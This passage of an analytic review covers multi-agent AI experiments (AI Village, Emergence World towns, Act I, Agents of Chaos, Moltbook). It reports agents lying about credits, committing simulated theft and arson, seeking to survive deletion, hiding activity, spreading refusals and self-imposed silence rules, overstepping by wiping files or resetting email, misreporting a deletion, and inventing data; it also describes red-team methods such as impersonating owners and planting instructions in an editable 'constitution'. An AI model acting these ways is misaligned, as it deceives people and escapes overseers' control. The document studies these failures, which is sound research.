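Researchers could also use the data to study whether the agents build on each other's work. So far, the agents seem to write far more than they read. Kozobarich found that they wrote guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and listed lessons that they later had to relearn. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 4,400 poems in roughly one to two weeks, including at least 23 versions of one called "The Financier". As in *TerraLingua*, a high rate of new artifacts doesn't prove open-ended progress.

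### From followers to joy

From July 6 to November 6, 2026, each agent had its own number to maximise. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to gain Twitter followers and reached about 145 before Twitter suspended the account. It then moved to a smaller site, where it had 63 followers in early November, after more than 500 posts. That week, an organiser told it to stop posting repetitive messages on Twitter.

GPT-5.6 Luna had to build as many good relationships as possible with agents outside the Village. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes how the agent posted one polite message to each of six projects, got no answer and then waited for months. Luna had written a rule in its memory to "remain silent" unless somebody makes a new and clearly limited request that mentions it by name. In August, an organiser asked whether waiting was the best approach. Luna conceded that it might not be and promised to look for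 useful preparation, but mostly went on waiting. The agent reads the rule at the start of every session, so one conversation was not enough to change its behaviour.

Luna's caution contrasts sharply with the Claude agents' 300 emails. The organisers' restrictions on outreach may have encouraged it, but Luna's own rules are much stricter. Caution was useful in the next goal, a census of the world's AI agents that began on November 11. Luna checked ten records whose authors were supposed to match the listed agents, found that none did, and recommended leaving them out. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved a set of twelve census items after looking at three of them.

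The goal until December 11 is "Maximize your own joy." On December 4, Luna was still waiting silently for a request.

### One copy of each model

Tekofsky treats the Village as evidence that certain behaviours can happen, and warns against using it to measure how often they do. The Village normally runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro's suspicion of its computer might be typical of the model, or it might come from a few unlucky misclicks that the model wrote down in 2025. Observing the same agent for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, because its later behaviour depends on the same early notes.

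Researchers could separate the effects of the model and its memory by starting ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty memories and giving another model a copy of Gemini's old memory file. If most of the fresh copies came to believe in sabotage, the model would be the main cause. If the other model adopted the belief from the file, the memory would be enough to produce it. The test of o3 with an empty memory was a small step in this direction.

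The organisers once ran a second copy of Opus 4.5, using a scaffold based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This is some evidence that the Village's own scaffold doesn't hold its agents back much compared with other general-purpose ones, though software designed for a particular task would probably do better. Having to work with a mouse and a screen did handicap the agents in 2025, especially the older models.

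The agents may also hinder one another. Gemini's complaints about broken software led others to doubt their own computers, and o3 spread so many false claims that the organisers removed it. The organisers now usually put the strongest model from each leading developer in a chat room separate from the weaker ones. They also tried giving one of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. The group had around ten agents by late 2025, so it was using several times as much computing. These trials were few and informal, but their results are consistent with the equal-budget comparisons of teams and single agents described earlier.

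## Emergence World: five simulated towns on different models

The AI Village usually runs one copy of each model. In spring 2026, the New York company Emergence AI instead filled whole towns with copies of a single model. Akkil and colleagues put ten agents in each of five identical towns for 15 days. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. Claude's town had no crime, while every agent in Grok's town was dead within four days. The paper also claims that agents change their behavior to match the agents around them, but its tables support this claim much less strongly.

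Two earlier projects had shown that language models could populate a town. In Smallville, which researchers from Stanford and Google built in 2023, 25 agents running on ChatGPT planned their days and socialised, as DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026) recounts. Each agent recorded what it observed, scored each memory for importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from its memories. In 2024, the start-up Altera put a thousand or more agents into the building game Minecraft in an experiment called Project Sid. Within four hours, the agents took up different occupations, traded in markets and developed the beginnings of a religion. Each project used models from only one company, and neither had binding laws.

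### How a town works

Each town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and follows New York's time and weather. Agents can read live news and search the internet. They act only by calling tools, one at a time, from a catalogue of more than 120. Some tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to walk to the town hall to vote. The ten residents have the same names and jobs in every town. Kade is the risk researcher, for example, and Flora is the resource strategist.

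Besides the three memory systems described in the first section, agents can write down core beliefs in what the prompt calls their "soul", which takes priority over everything else in their context.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents regularly present their recent achievements to one another and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give one another credits or steal up to ten at a time.

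A proposal becomes law when 70% of the agents vote for it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more. An AI administrator outside the town then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one.

### What happened in each town

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
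|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | Most of any town, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

Crimes here are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The mixed town's total of 237 comes from the paper's breakdown by agent. The paper only plots curves for the other towns, so their totals come from the company's blog post. In that post, Akkil and colleagues put the mixed town's total at 352, and press accounts such as heise's *Research simulation* repeated that number. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another, but the higher count would only raise the mixed town's total to 265. All of these totals are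 therefore approximate, but no plausible error could explain the difference between 0 and 683.

Crime and survival had little to do with each other. The Gemini agents all survived despite committing the most crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and all died within seven days. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) attributes those deaths to the agents failing to prioritise their own survival. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on any.

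The paper defines collapse as having fewer than half the agents left. By that definition, the GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town collapsed, as Grok's did. But the paper classifies the GPT-5-mini town as "dysfunction without governance", a type that its criteria limit to towns with an intact population.

Akkil and colleagues treat approval rates above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the Claude town's rate was 98%. The voting rule hides some opposition, because a proposal passes as soon as it gets its sixth vote in favour and the remaining agents never have to vote. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so this probably happened often. But it can't explain why there were hardly any votes against. If three of the nine voters opposed a proposal and everyone voted in random order, at least one opponent would vote before the sixth supporter 83 times out of 84. The Claude agents seem to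 have agreed to almost everything, much like the agents in the AI Village.

The mixed town did best on several measures of variety. At least three of its agents visited each building, and at least three used each of 82% of the standard tools, compared with 77% in the Gemini town and 73% in the Claude town. It also produced the most public writing and the widest range of relationships. This is consistent with different companions broadening behaviour, but the differences are modest and come from a single run.

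Some of that writing built on earlier work, which was rare in the AI Village. On day 12, Lovely, one of the mixed town's two Claude agents, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions by the residents. Lovely cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade, the other Claude agent, and made four predictions with probabilities. Lovely also built a brick monument to the dead. But agents rarely extended what the towns could do. They could write new tools and share them with everyone, but agents across all five towns wrote only two and used them nine times in total.

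The mixed town's survivors also tried to replace the dead. The administrator marked a proposal to create an agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival, with a welcome protocol and a letter. An official record supported their false belief, so they had better grounds for it than the AI Village agents had for believing in their nonexistent contact list.

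### Eighteen lies in a town without crime

An agent that is short of credits can ask its neighbours for help, and some agents pretended to be short. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it a credit, even though the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Counts of punches, thefts and fires don't include these lies.

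Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns, in batches of 50, and flag those that looked deceptive. They then checked every flag against the simulation's records of credit transfers, votes, proposals and actions. They also looked at timing, because an agent might have repeated an old balance by mistake. One Grok agent kept announcing that it was dying while it held about 15 credits, over a period long enough to rule out an outdated prompt.

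| Town | Flags | Confirmed lies | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the declared experiments, Claude agents agreed to spread a false claim to see who would believe it. Excluding these experiments, 39 of the 81 flags were confirmed lies.

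The judge's accuracy depended on the town it was judging. Its false alarms included truthful reports of crimes, as when a Gemini agent correctly complained that its neighbour Anvil had stolen five credits and started a fire. The judge also classed genuine offers to buy votes as lies. The Claude town had no crimes to report, which probably helps to explain why it had no false alarms. Relying on the raw flags would have made the Claude and mixed towns look equally dishonest.

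This check is much more thorough than El and Zou's, which covered 20 messages for each detector. It was possible because a simulation keeps a complete record of what is true inside it. But the researchers checked only the actions that the judge had flagged, so they know how often its flags were wrong but not how many lies it missed. The judge also saw at most 300 characters of each action's details, which would hide subtler deception.

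Checking against a ledger is also more likely to catch lies about things the ledger records. Nine of the mixed town's flags concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute. If all nine were lies, the mixed town would have 21 lies and the Claude town would no longer have the most.

The Claude town's lead is doubtful for other reasons too. An appeal sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and all 29 Claude flags came from only about six episodes. The Claude town also had ten living agents for the entire run, so its 18 lies were spread over 150 agent-days, or 0.12 per agent per day. Grok's town had four lies in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10. The audit therefore suggests that Claude agents lied about as often as Grok agents did, but committed none of the crimes.

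The instructions may explain the contrast. Akkil and colleagues write that the rules also prohibited deception, but the prompts and the constitution printed in their appendix label only violence, theft and arson as crimes. Claude agents may have kept to the written rules and been less careful about conduct those rules didn't cover. Adding a sentence that makes lying a crime would test this.

The timing of the lies is the study's best argument for long runs. The judge flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, so a one-week test would have missed the lies. This also counts against the paper's suggestion that the first week is enough to predict how a town will turn out, though it may be enough to predict crime.

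Agents offered corrupt deals much more often than they carried them out. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the audit confirmed two traded votes, one of them for a payment that the recipient later returned, and no completed bribes.

### Did the mixed town change its residents?

Akkil and colleagues see normative drift (neighbours changing how closely an agent follows rules) in the mixed town, and their blog post suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The main evidence is a comparison of how often each model's agents broke the rules in their own town and in the mixed one, per 100 actions:

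| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The rise in Claude's violations, the result that attracted attention, consists of three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, committed all three in one episode on day 10. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had twice burned down Kade's home. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The threat doesn't meet the paper's definition of a crime. Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke no rules.

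Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one. If every action in either town was equally likely to be an outburst, a single outburst had a 69% chance of happening in the mixed town, just because Kade did more there. The numbers alone are therefore no evidence that Kade changed.

What happened to Kade is better evidence than the numbers that the mixed town mattered, since nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town. But it suggests that Kade was provoked, not that Kade had learned a new norm. An agent that saw theft as normal would presumably have stolen from other neighbours as well, and Kade never did. To test this, researchers could put a scripted arsonist into an otherwise peaceful town of Claude agents. If the victim retaliated there too, provocation would be a sufficient explanation. If Claude agents began stealing in a town where others stole but left them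 alone, that would be evidence of a learned norm.

Grok's change is about a hundred times larger and in the opposite direction. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to a law-abiding majority that restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere they praise the two Claude agents for resisting a "high-violation majority" in the same town. The first description is more accurate, because eight of the ten residents together committed only 21 of the 237 violations. If the explanation is right, mixing models made the Grok agents far safer, which is more encouraging than the result in the headlines.

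But Grok agents could have become less violent without adopting anyone's norms, if calmer neighbours gave them fewer fights to continue. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day and Anchor hit back within a minute. Suppose every attack has a probability r of provoking another. One unprovoked attack then leads to 1/(1 − r) attacks on average, counting itself, which is 10 if r = 0.9 and about 1.1 if r = 0.1. A group that usually hits back can therefore be nine times as violent as one that rarely does, even if its members are no more likely to start a fight.

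The Grok agents' jobs also differed between the two towns. In the mixed town, the three Grok agents were Genome (the scientist), Anvil (the architect) and Blackbox (the intelligence specialist). Anchor and Flora, which were among the agents in the first fights in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Anchor's job description recommends physical confrontations, and Flora's recommends destabilising rivals. Blackbox, which is instructed to "take what you can", committed nine of the ten Grok violations in the mixed town.

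Akkil and colleagues reply that rates depend on the model, not the job, because Kade's rate was 0.07% on Claude but 3.6% on Grok. This shows that the model matters, but the job could matter too. A fairer test would compare Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the Grok town with the same three in the mixed town, which should be possible using the logs.

The behavior of the Gemini agents is the hardest to explain by model or population. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, while Anchor, on the same model in the same town, committed three. Flora's rate was 13 times Anchor's (7.8% against 0.6%), a larger gap than the one between Grok's two towns. The job descriptions don't explain the difference either, since Anchor's called most openly for confrontation. Flora's own past may have mattered more. It burned three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12, and each fire was added to the memory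 it acted on next. Running the same town several times from empty memories would show whether Flora becomes the arsonist every time.

### Why the crime wave stopped

The mixed town was the only one where crime rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, from the blog post, is that seven of them had died. At least one of the two main offenders was among the dead, since Kade and Lovely were two of the three survivors.

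Deaths are a weaker explanation for Grok's low crime rate, because a dead agent stops adding to both the action count and the crime count. Deaths may still have reduced how much behavior there was to observe. The three Grok agents averaged about 760 actions each, compared with more than 4,000 for each Claude agent.

The blog post reports that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal and called this in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict quotes the company calling it the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate. In *The World that deleted itself*, reamby interprets the vote as a considered judgement that the town was not worth staying in.

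Both accounts leave out the other voters. A removal needs 70% of the votes, so most of the town must already have wanted Mira gone. The event probably took place in the mixed town, because nobody died in the Claude and Gemini towns and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. If so, the residents used their laws to remove an agent responsible for 43% of the crimes, with that agent's consent, which would be one of the study's clearer examples of self-government working.

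### Tools that invite violence

Agents could commit arson only because the designers had given them an arson tool. The designers described arson as an extreme criminal act, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Agents also had a need called influence. The prompt lists punching and intimidating people among the ways to restore it, but adds that physical violence is criminal. Agents were told that they would lose energy and influence faster if they were passive. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

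This is the main point of the independent criticism so far. alphai.cz (2026) advises taking the results with a grain of salt because so much depends on how the developers build the world. reamby argues that the outcomes are findings about a designed setting as well as about the models, and that words such as "collapse" carry the designers' assumptions about what a working society looks like. (The essay wrongly says that the mixed town died out.)

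The criticism applies mostly to the absolute numbers. The 683 crimes in the Gemini town over a fortnight don't predict how Gemini agents would behave in a company's accounts department. The comparison between models is more robust, because every town had the same prompts and tools, but it is hard to interpret. A phrase like "your character" invites a model to act a part, so the Claude agents may have committed fewer crimes because they were more law-abiding or because they were less willing to play a villain.

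The models also differed in capability. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models to limit the cost of a long run, and say that flagship models might behave differently. The Grok model was a version that doesn't reason before acting, which could explain some of the instant retaliation. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, while the other three were closer to budget models, so some of the Claude town's success may reflect ability rather than values. Working out how to stay alive depends partly on competence, and the GPT-5-mini agents failed to do it even though they harmed no one.

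The results come from one representative run per town. The company ran each configuration several times and reports that the overall outcomes were consistent, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the Claude and Gemini towns. It has not reported the numbers from the other runs. Those would be especially useful for evaluating the claim about drift, because they would help establish whether Claude agents usually break rules when they share a town with other models or Kade did so only in this run.

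The company's explanation also accounts for only some of the crimes. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers say the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That could be true of Flora, but in the Grok town five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

Emergence AI sells agent systems to businesses, and it uses the study to argue for guardrails based on formal verification, meaning software that provably blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. Such software would have stopped the fires, as would leaving out the arson tool. The Claude agents' lies would be harder to block, because they were told in ordinary messages, which any useful agent needs to be able to send. The software could check a claim about credits against the ledger, as the researchers did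 afterwards, but there is no similar record for checking most of what agents tell each other.

### The second season

A second season began on June 29, 2026. Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said in a JDN interview (*Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)*, 2026) that the ten characters and their roles were unchanged, but that Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models had joined the original four model families. The company also planned to stage "black swan" events that the agents could not anticipate. In the project's code repository, Akkil and colleagues had announced stronger models for this season, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a reasoning version of Grok.

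华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes a 16-day run of seven towns in which the researchers exposed the agents to phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted another agent's false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" a resident. The researchers also say that agents gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers found hard to understand and tried to hide their activities. When the agents thought that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

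The summary shows that these things happened, but not how often or on which models. The new season changed the models and added the shocks at the same time, so it is hard to attribute any difference from the first season to either change. If each of the seven model families had its own town, then no town mixed models, and the claim about normative drift would rest on the first season alone.

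## Models and people in shared chat communities

Only AI agents lived in Emergence World's towns. In a shared chat community, people talk to the agents, give them orders and sometimes try to trick them. Their involvement brings out behaviour that can't appear in a town of models, but it also makes an agent's behaviour harder to interpret, because a person may have prompted it.

### Act I

Act I began in 2024 on the chat service Discord, as a community where people and about ten AI characters talked freely. In most evaluations, a researcher asks questions and a model answers. Act I's founder, a developer known as ampdot, argued in a funding appeal on Manifund that this creates "contrived and sanitized scenarios", unlike a future in which many independently controlled agents deal with one another and with people. A one-on-one interview also can't show how a model reacts to other models.

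In Act I, any member, human or AI, could start a conversation, choose whom to answer and drop out again. The members included Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B. There were also characters such as the French scientist François Arago, played by a base model. Three or four people typically took part each day, for several hours, and the models never ran unattended. ampdot reports several effects of this company:

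- When Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests, other models started refusing too. Some agents that had seen and discussed these refusals became less likely to copy them.
- Models picked up one another's personalities. Gemini, for example, took on habits of the base models.
- Agents running on Claude 3 Opus came to describe themselves as a single collective being, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they shared a model.

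Refusals may have spread simply because base models continue whatever text they see. A conversation full of refusals makes another refusal likely, whoever wrote them. Researchers could test this by replaying a conversation with Sonnet's refusals removed, and again with a person refusing in the same words. Act I made no such comparisons. The appeal also gives no counts of how often refusals spread, and members presumably shared the strangest episodes most. Act I is a good source of hypotheses, but it can't show how common these effects are or what causes them.

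Its most active human member, known as janus, founded the research institute Anima Labs with Antra Tessera in 2025. The institute still observes models in Discord communities, and its *Connectome* describes software for long-lived agents that speak as participants rather than assistants. But the institute's two named research programmes use more conventional methods. *Still Alive* consists of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their retirement. All current Claude models said they would prefer to continue, even when the interviewers had very different attitudes. *Latent Affect* examined how four open models represent emotions internally. Neither programme measures how models influence one another in a group.

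### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents on private Discord servers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 cases from the study. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, 20 gigabytes of storage and access to system commands. It could also rewrite its own instructions. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal assistants. Each agent had an owner who had set it up, but anyone on the server could talk to it.

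OpenClaw's security advice warns against this arrangement, so the failures don't show what happens when people follow the advice. The agents were also less independent than the set-up suggests, because people initiated most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work alone.

On the study's website, Shapira and colleagues class ten of the cases as vulnerabilities and six as safe behaviour. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attack.

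### Unclear authority

The agents carried out most requests that looked harmless, no matter who made them. An agent called Ash gave a stranger who claimed to be short of time a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number that appeared in one of its owner's emails, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the text without removing the number.

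Ash also followed instructions from a researcher who posed as its owner. It refused at first, in a channel where the two had already spoken, because it detected that the account was not the owner's. In a new private channel, it had no record of that exchange and accepted the displayed name. It then wiped its memory and instruction files and gave the researcher administrative access. In a later test, another impostor got Ash to email a defamatory warning to all its contacts.

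One researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" that they wrote together in an online document. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

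A model's provider can also restrict an agent's behaviour in ways that neither the agent's owner nor its users can see. Quinn, an agent running on Kimi, repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when asked about Hong Kong politics. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the provider's restrictions.

They consider unclear authority a basic limitation of current agents. A model reads its owner's instructions, strangers' messages and outside documents as one stream of text, and nothing in the text proves where it came from. The scaffold could partly remedy this by checking the sender's account and blocking dangerous commands from anyone but the owner, whatever the model has concluded.

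The agents did better when a request looked like an attack. Ash refused more than 14 different attempts to override its rules or make it spread malicious instructions, and it would not forge an email's sender. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails. These refusals are encouraging, but they don't show that the agents were immune. An agent that gave in to 15% of such attempts would still have about a 10% chance of refusing 14 in a row (0.85¹⁴ ≈ 0.10).

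### Poor judgement of proportion

In the best-known case, Ash disabled its own email to protect a secret. A researcher had emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep this confidential. Ash let slip in public that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so under pressure it suggested resetting its entire email set-up, asked the researcher to confirm, and then carried out the reset.

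Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it had wiped only the software on its own machine. Ash's owner found the email still in the account on the provider's website. Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password. It sensibly asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the email gone instead of the owner, who then had to reinstall everything.

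Ash also had trouble judging when it had apologised enough. After it published a document naming six researchers without their consent, one of them complained, and Ash offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer as inadequate, until Ash had deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It refused to show the researcher its full memory file, and it offered to delete that file but then refused. The owner ended the episode by telling Ash in one message that the server was Ash's and that it could stay.

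Other agents overreacted to ordinary requests. When asked to remember their conversations with a researcher, Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, each created a file without telling their owner, and the file grew with every exchange. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two programs that would have run forever.

### Influence from other agents

Agents shared both useful skills and harmful instructions with each other. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked out together why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. Ash sent Jarvis a link to the compromised constitution without being asked.

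Doug also noticed that a researcher had asked both agents to move files, and warned Mira that this looked like manipulation. Mira had already complied, but promised to refuse such requests in future. This is one of the study's most hopeful cases, since nobody had told the agents to look out for each other. However, the researchers found no trace of the promise in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept it for long.

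In another test, someone emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, and Mira praised their agreement as "good redundancy". But they had checked the story by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen, so their agreement added no evidence, as with the AI Village's nonexistent contact list.

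Two agents can also keep a conversation going between themselves. A researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they talked for about an hour, designing a protocol for working together, before they stopped on their own. An earlier exchange had seemed endless, and Flux's owner panicked and shut it down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

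### Personal agents in a temporary village

In June 2026, residents of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long village for people interested in technology and community experiments, used similar agents for everyday purposes. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes the trial, which the institute ran with the village's organiser, Edge City. There were 239 agents, each with its own memory, and residents sent them 4,866 recorded messages, or about 20 per agent. Most early questions were practical, such as where dinner was or which talks to attend.

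The agents also looked for people their owners might want to meet. Residents told their agents what they were hoping for, which could be a co-founder, advice on moving house or a buyer for a spare bottle of milk. The agents then negotiated with one another over possible introductions:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wishes that residents shared | 505 |
| Possible connections found | 9,688 |
| Introductions suggested to residents | 572 |
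| Introductions accepted | 147 |

Residents accepted about a quarter of the suggestions. For accepted connections, the agents typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds, while the two people took a median of 20 hours to agree. An accepted introduction means that two people started chatting, but not necessarily that they benefited. There was also no comparison group, so some of these people might well have met without an introduction.

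Residents complained that agents invented personal details about them and attributed to them ideas they had never had. The agents used up a shared supply of computing credits. Some residents also had more promising introductions than they could follow up. This can happen even when every agent serves its owner well. For example, if each agent arranges two meetings a day for its owner, the average resident ends up with four, because each meeting also takes up another resident's time.

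Residents also created 82 AI representatives, which divided $10,000 in real money among projects that included a sauna and a trauma-imaging study. One owner said their representative voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. The residents did not confirm the final allocation, so nobody knows how closely it matched what they wanted.

### Who is behind the posts on Moltbook?

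Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous when its agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a lobster-themed religion and call for the end of humanity. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that the site had 2.4 million posts by March 29, and warns that outsiders can't tell whether they are seeing an agent acting alone, an agent following a person's directions or a person posing as an agent.

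Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes agents on a regular schedule, whereas people prompt them at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give 1.44. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced.

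The first figure is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule doesn't have to post every time. If it posts at random on a share p of its visits, its score is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of them. An agent that posts on a fifth of its visits scores 0.89. The figure for the human-influenced group is more reliable, because random skipping alone never raises the score above 1, though breakdowns and schedule changes can.

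Li also reports that none of six viral themes started with a clearly autonomous agent, but the timing method could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous ones 51% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that people were behind the themes. Li treats a platform outage as the main test of the method, but that test is also inconclusive because Li says in one place that human-influenced agents came back first and in another that autonomous ones did.

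Other evidence suggests that humans play a large role. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaks during North American and European business hours. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners also shape agents they aren't actively prompting, because they write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, so they knew exactly what each agent had been told. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words when only the personality file changed, and from 92 to 216 when only the model changed. Each setting had only one agent, and the one that averaged 9 words had been told to speak rarely, so the results mainly show that agents follow the instructions in their files.

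Owners may also influence their agents without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that agents resembled their owners more than they resembled random users in topics, values and style. This held even for agents without a public biography. Luo and colleagues suggest that agents pick up these traits through everyday use, but agents without a public biography may still have a detailed private personality file, which could also explain the resemblance. The study also found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed personal information about their owners.

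The platform is a third influence. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist they regularly download. An agent can therefore post without prompting from its owner and still be following the platform's instructions. They also found little real conversation, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

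This leaves less room for agents to influence one another, though they may do so to some extent. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted from their stated personalities. Owners could be partly responsible even for this, because they can also see popular posts and ask for more like them.

### What people add

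People are much more persistent than most models. The AI Village's agents rarely refuse each other's requests, but they also rarely keep pushing after a refusal the way the researcher with the constitution did. If an agent gives in to 10% of attempts, somebody who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A community made up only of cooperative models could run for months without exposing this weakness.

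People also give agents conflicting duties. The residents of Emergence World had equal standing, so none had to decide whether a stranger could overrule its owner. Many of the worst failures in *Agents of Chaos* arose from that decision, and any agent that handles one person's email while talking to others will have to make it.

On the other hand, people can stop a mistake from growing. Ash's owner discovered that the secret still existed, and ended the dispute over the apology with a single message. Nobody interrupted Claudius and its AI manager when they chatted through the night. Human help can also make agents' results look better, as when viewers helped the AI Village's agents until the organisers closed the chat to the viewers.

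Researchers could separate these effects by recording every human message and running two copies of a community from the same starting memories, one with people and one without. Shapira and colleagues published logs that link many of the agents' actions to the messages that prompted them. Moltbook's public data includes millions of posts but not what owners tell their agents in private, so it can't replace a full record of human messages.

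## How much these environments can measure

Most of the worlds in the preceding sections ran once or a few times, and researchers learned about them largely by reading logs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* defends this way of working. It describes an open-world evaluation by five features, none of them decisive alone:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services.
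- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are few tasks, so people can examine each run closely.
- People may help when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- The findings come mainly from the logs, not from one score.

Project Vend and the AI Village fit this description. Vending-Bench 2, with its simulated customers and leaderboard, is closer to an ordinary benchmark.

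### The case for long, qualitative tests

Ordinary benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a model may score well without having the wider skill. A capable model may also fail because of a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it can contact a website. Someone watching a single run can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue, but this isn't practical for hundreds of tasks. The researchers mainly want to know the upper limit of what agents can do, so that companies and governments have time to prepare before an ability becomes common.

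In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish an iPhone app using the OpenClaw scaffold. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent forgot where to find its login details.

On a benchmark this would count as a pass. The logs also show that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with other missing information. While it waited for Apple to reply, it cut the cost of its checks from $35 to $3 an hour without being prompted. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

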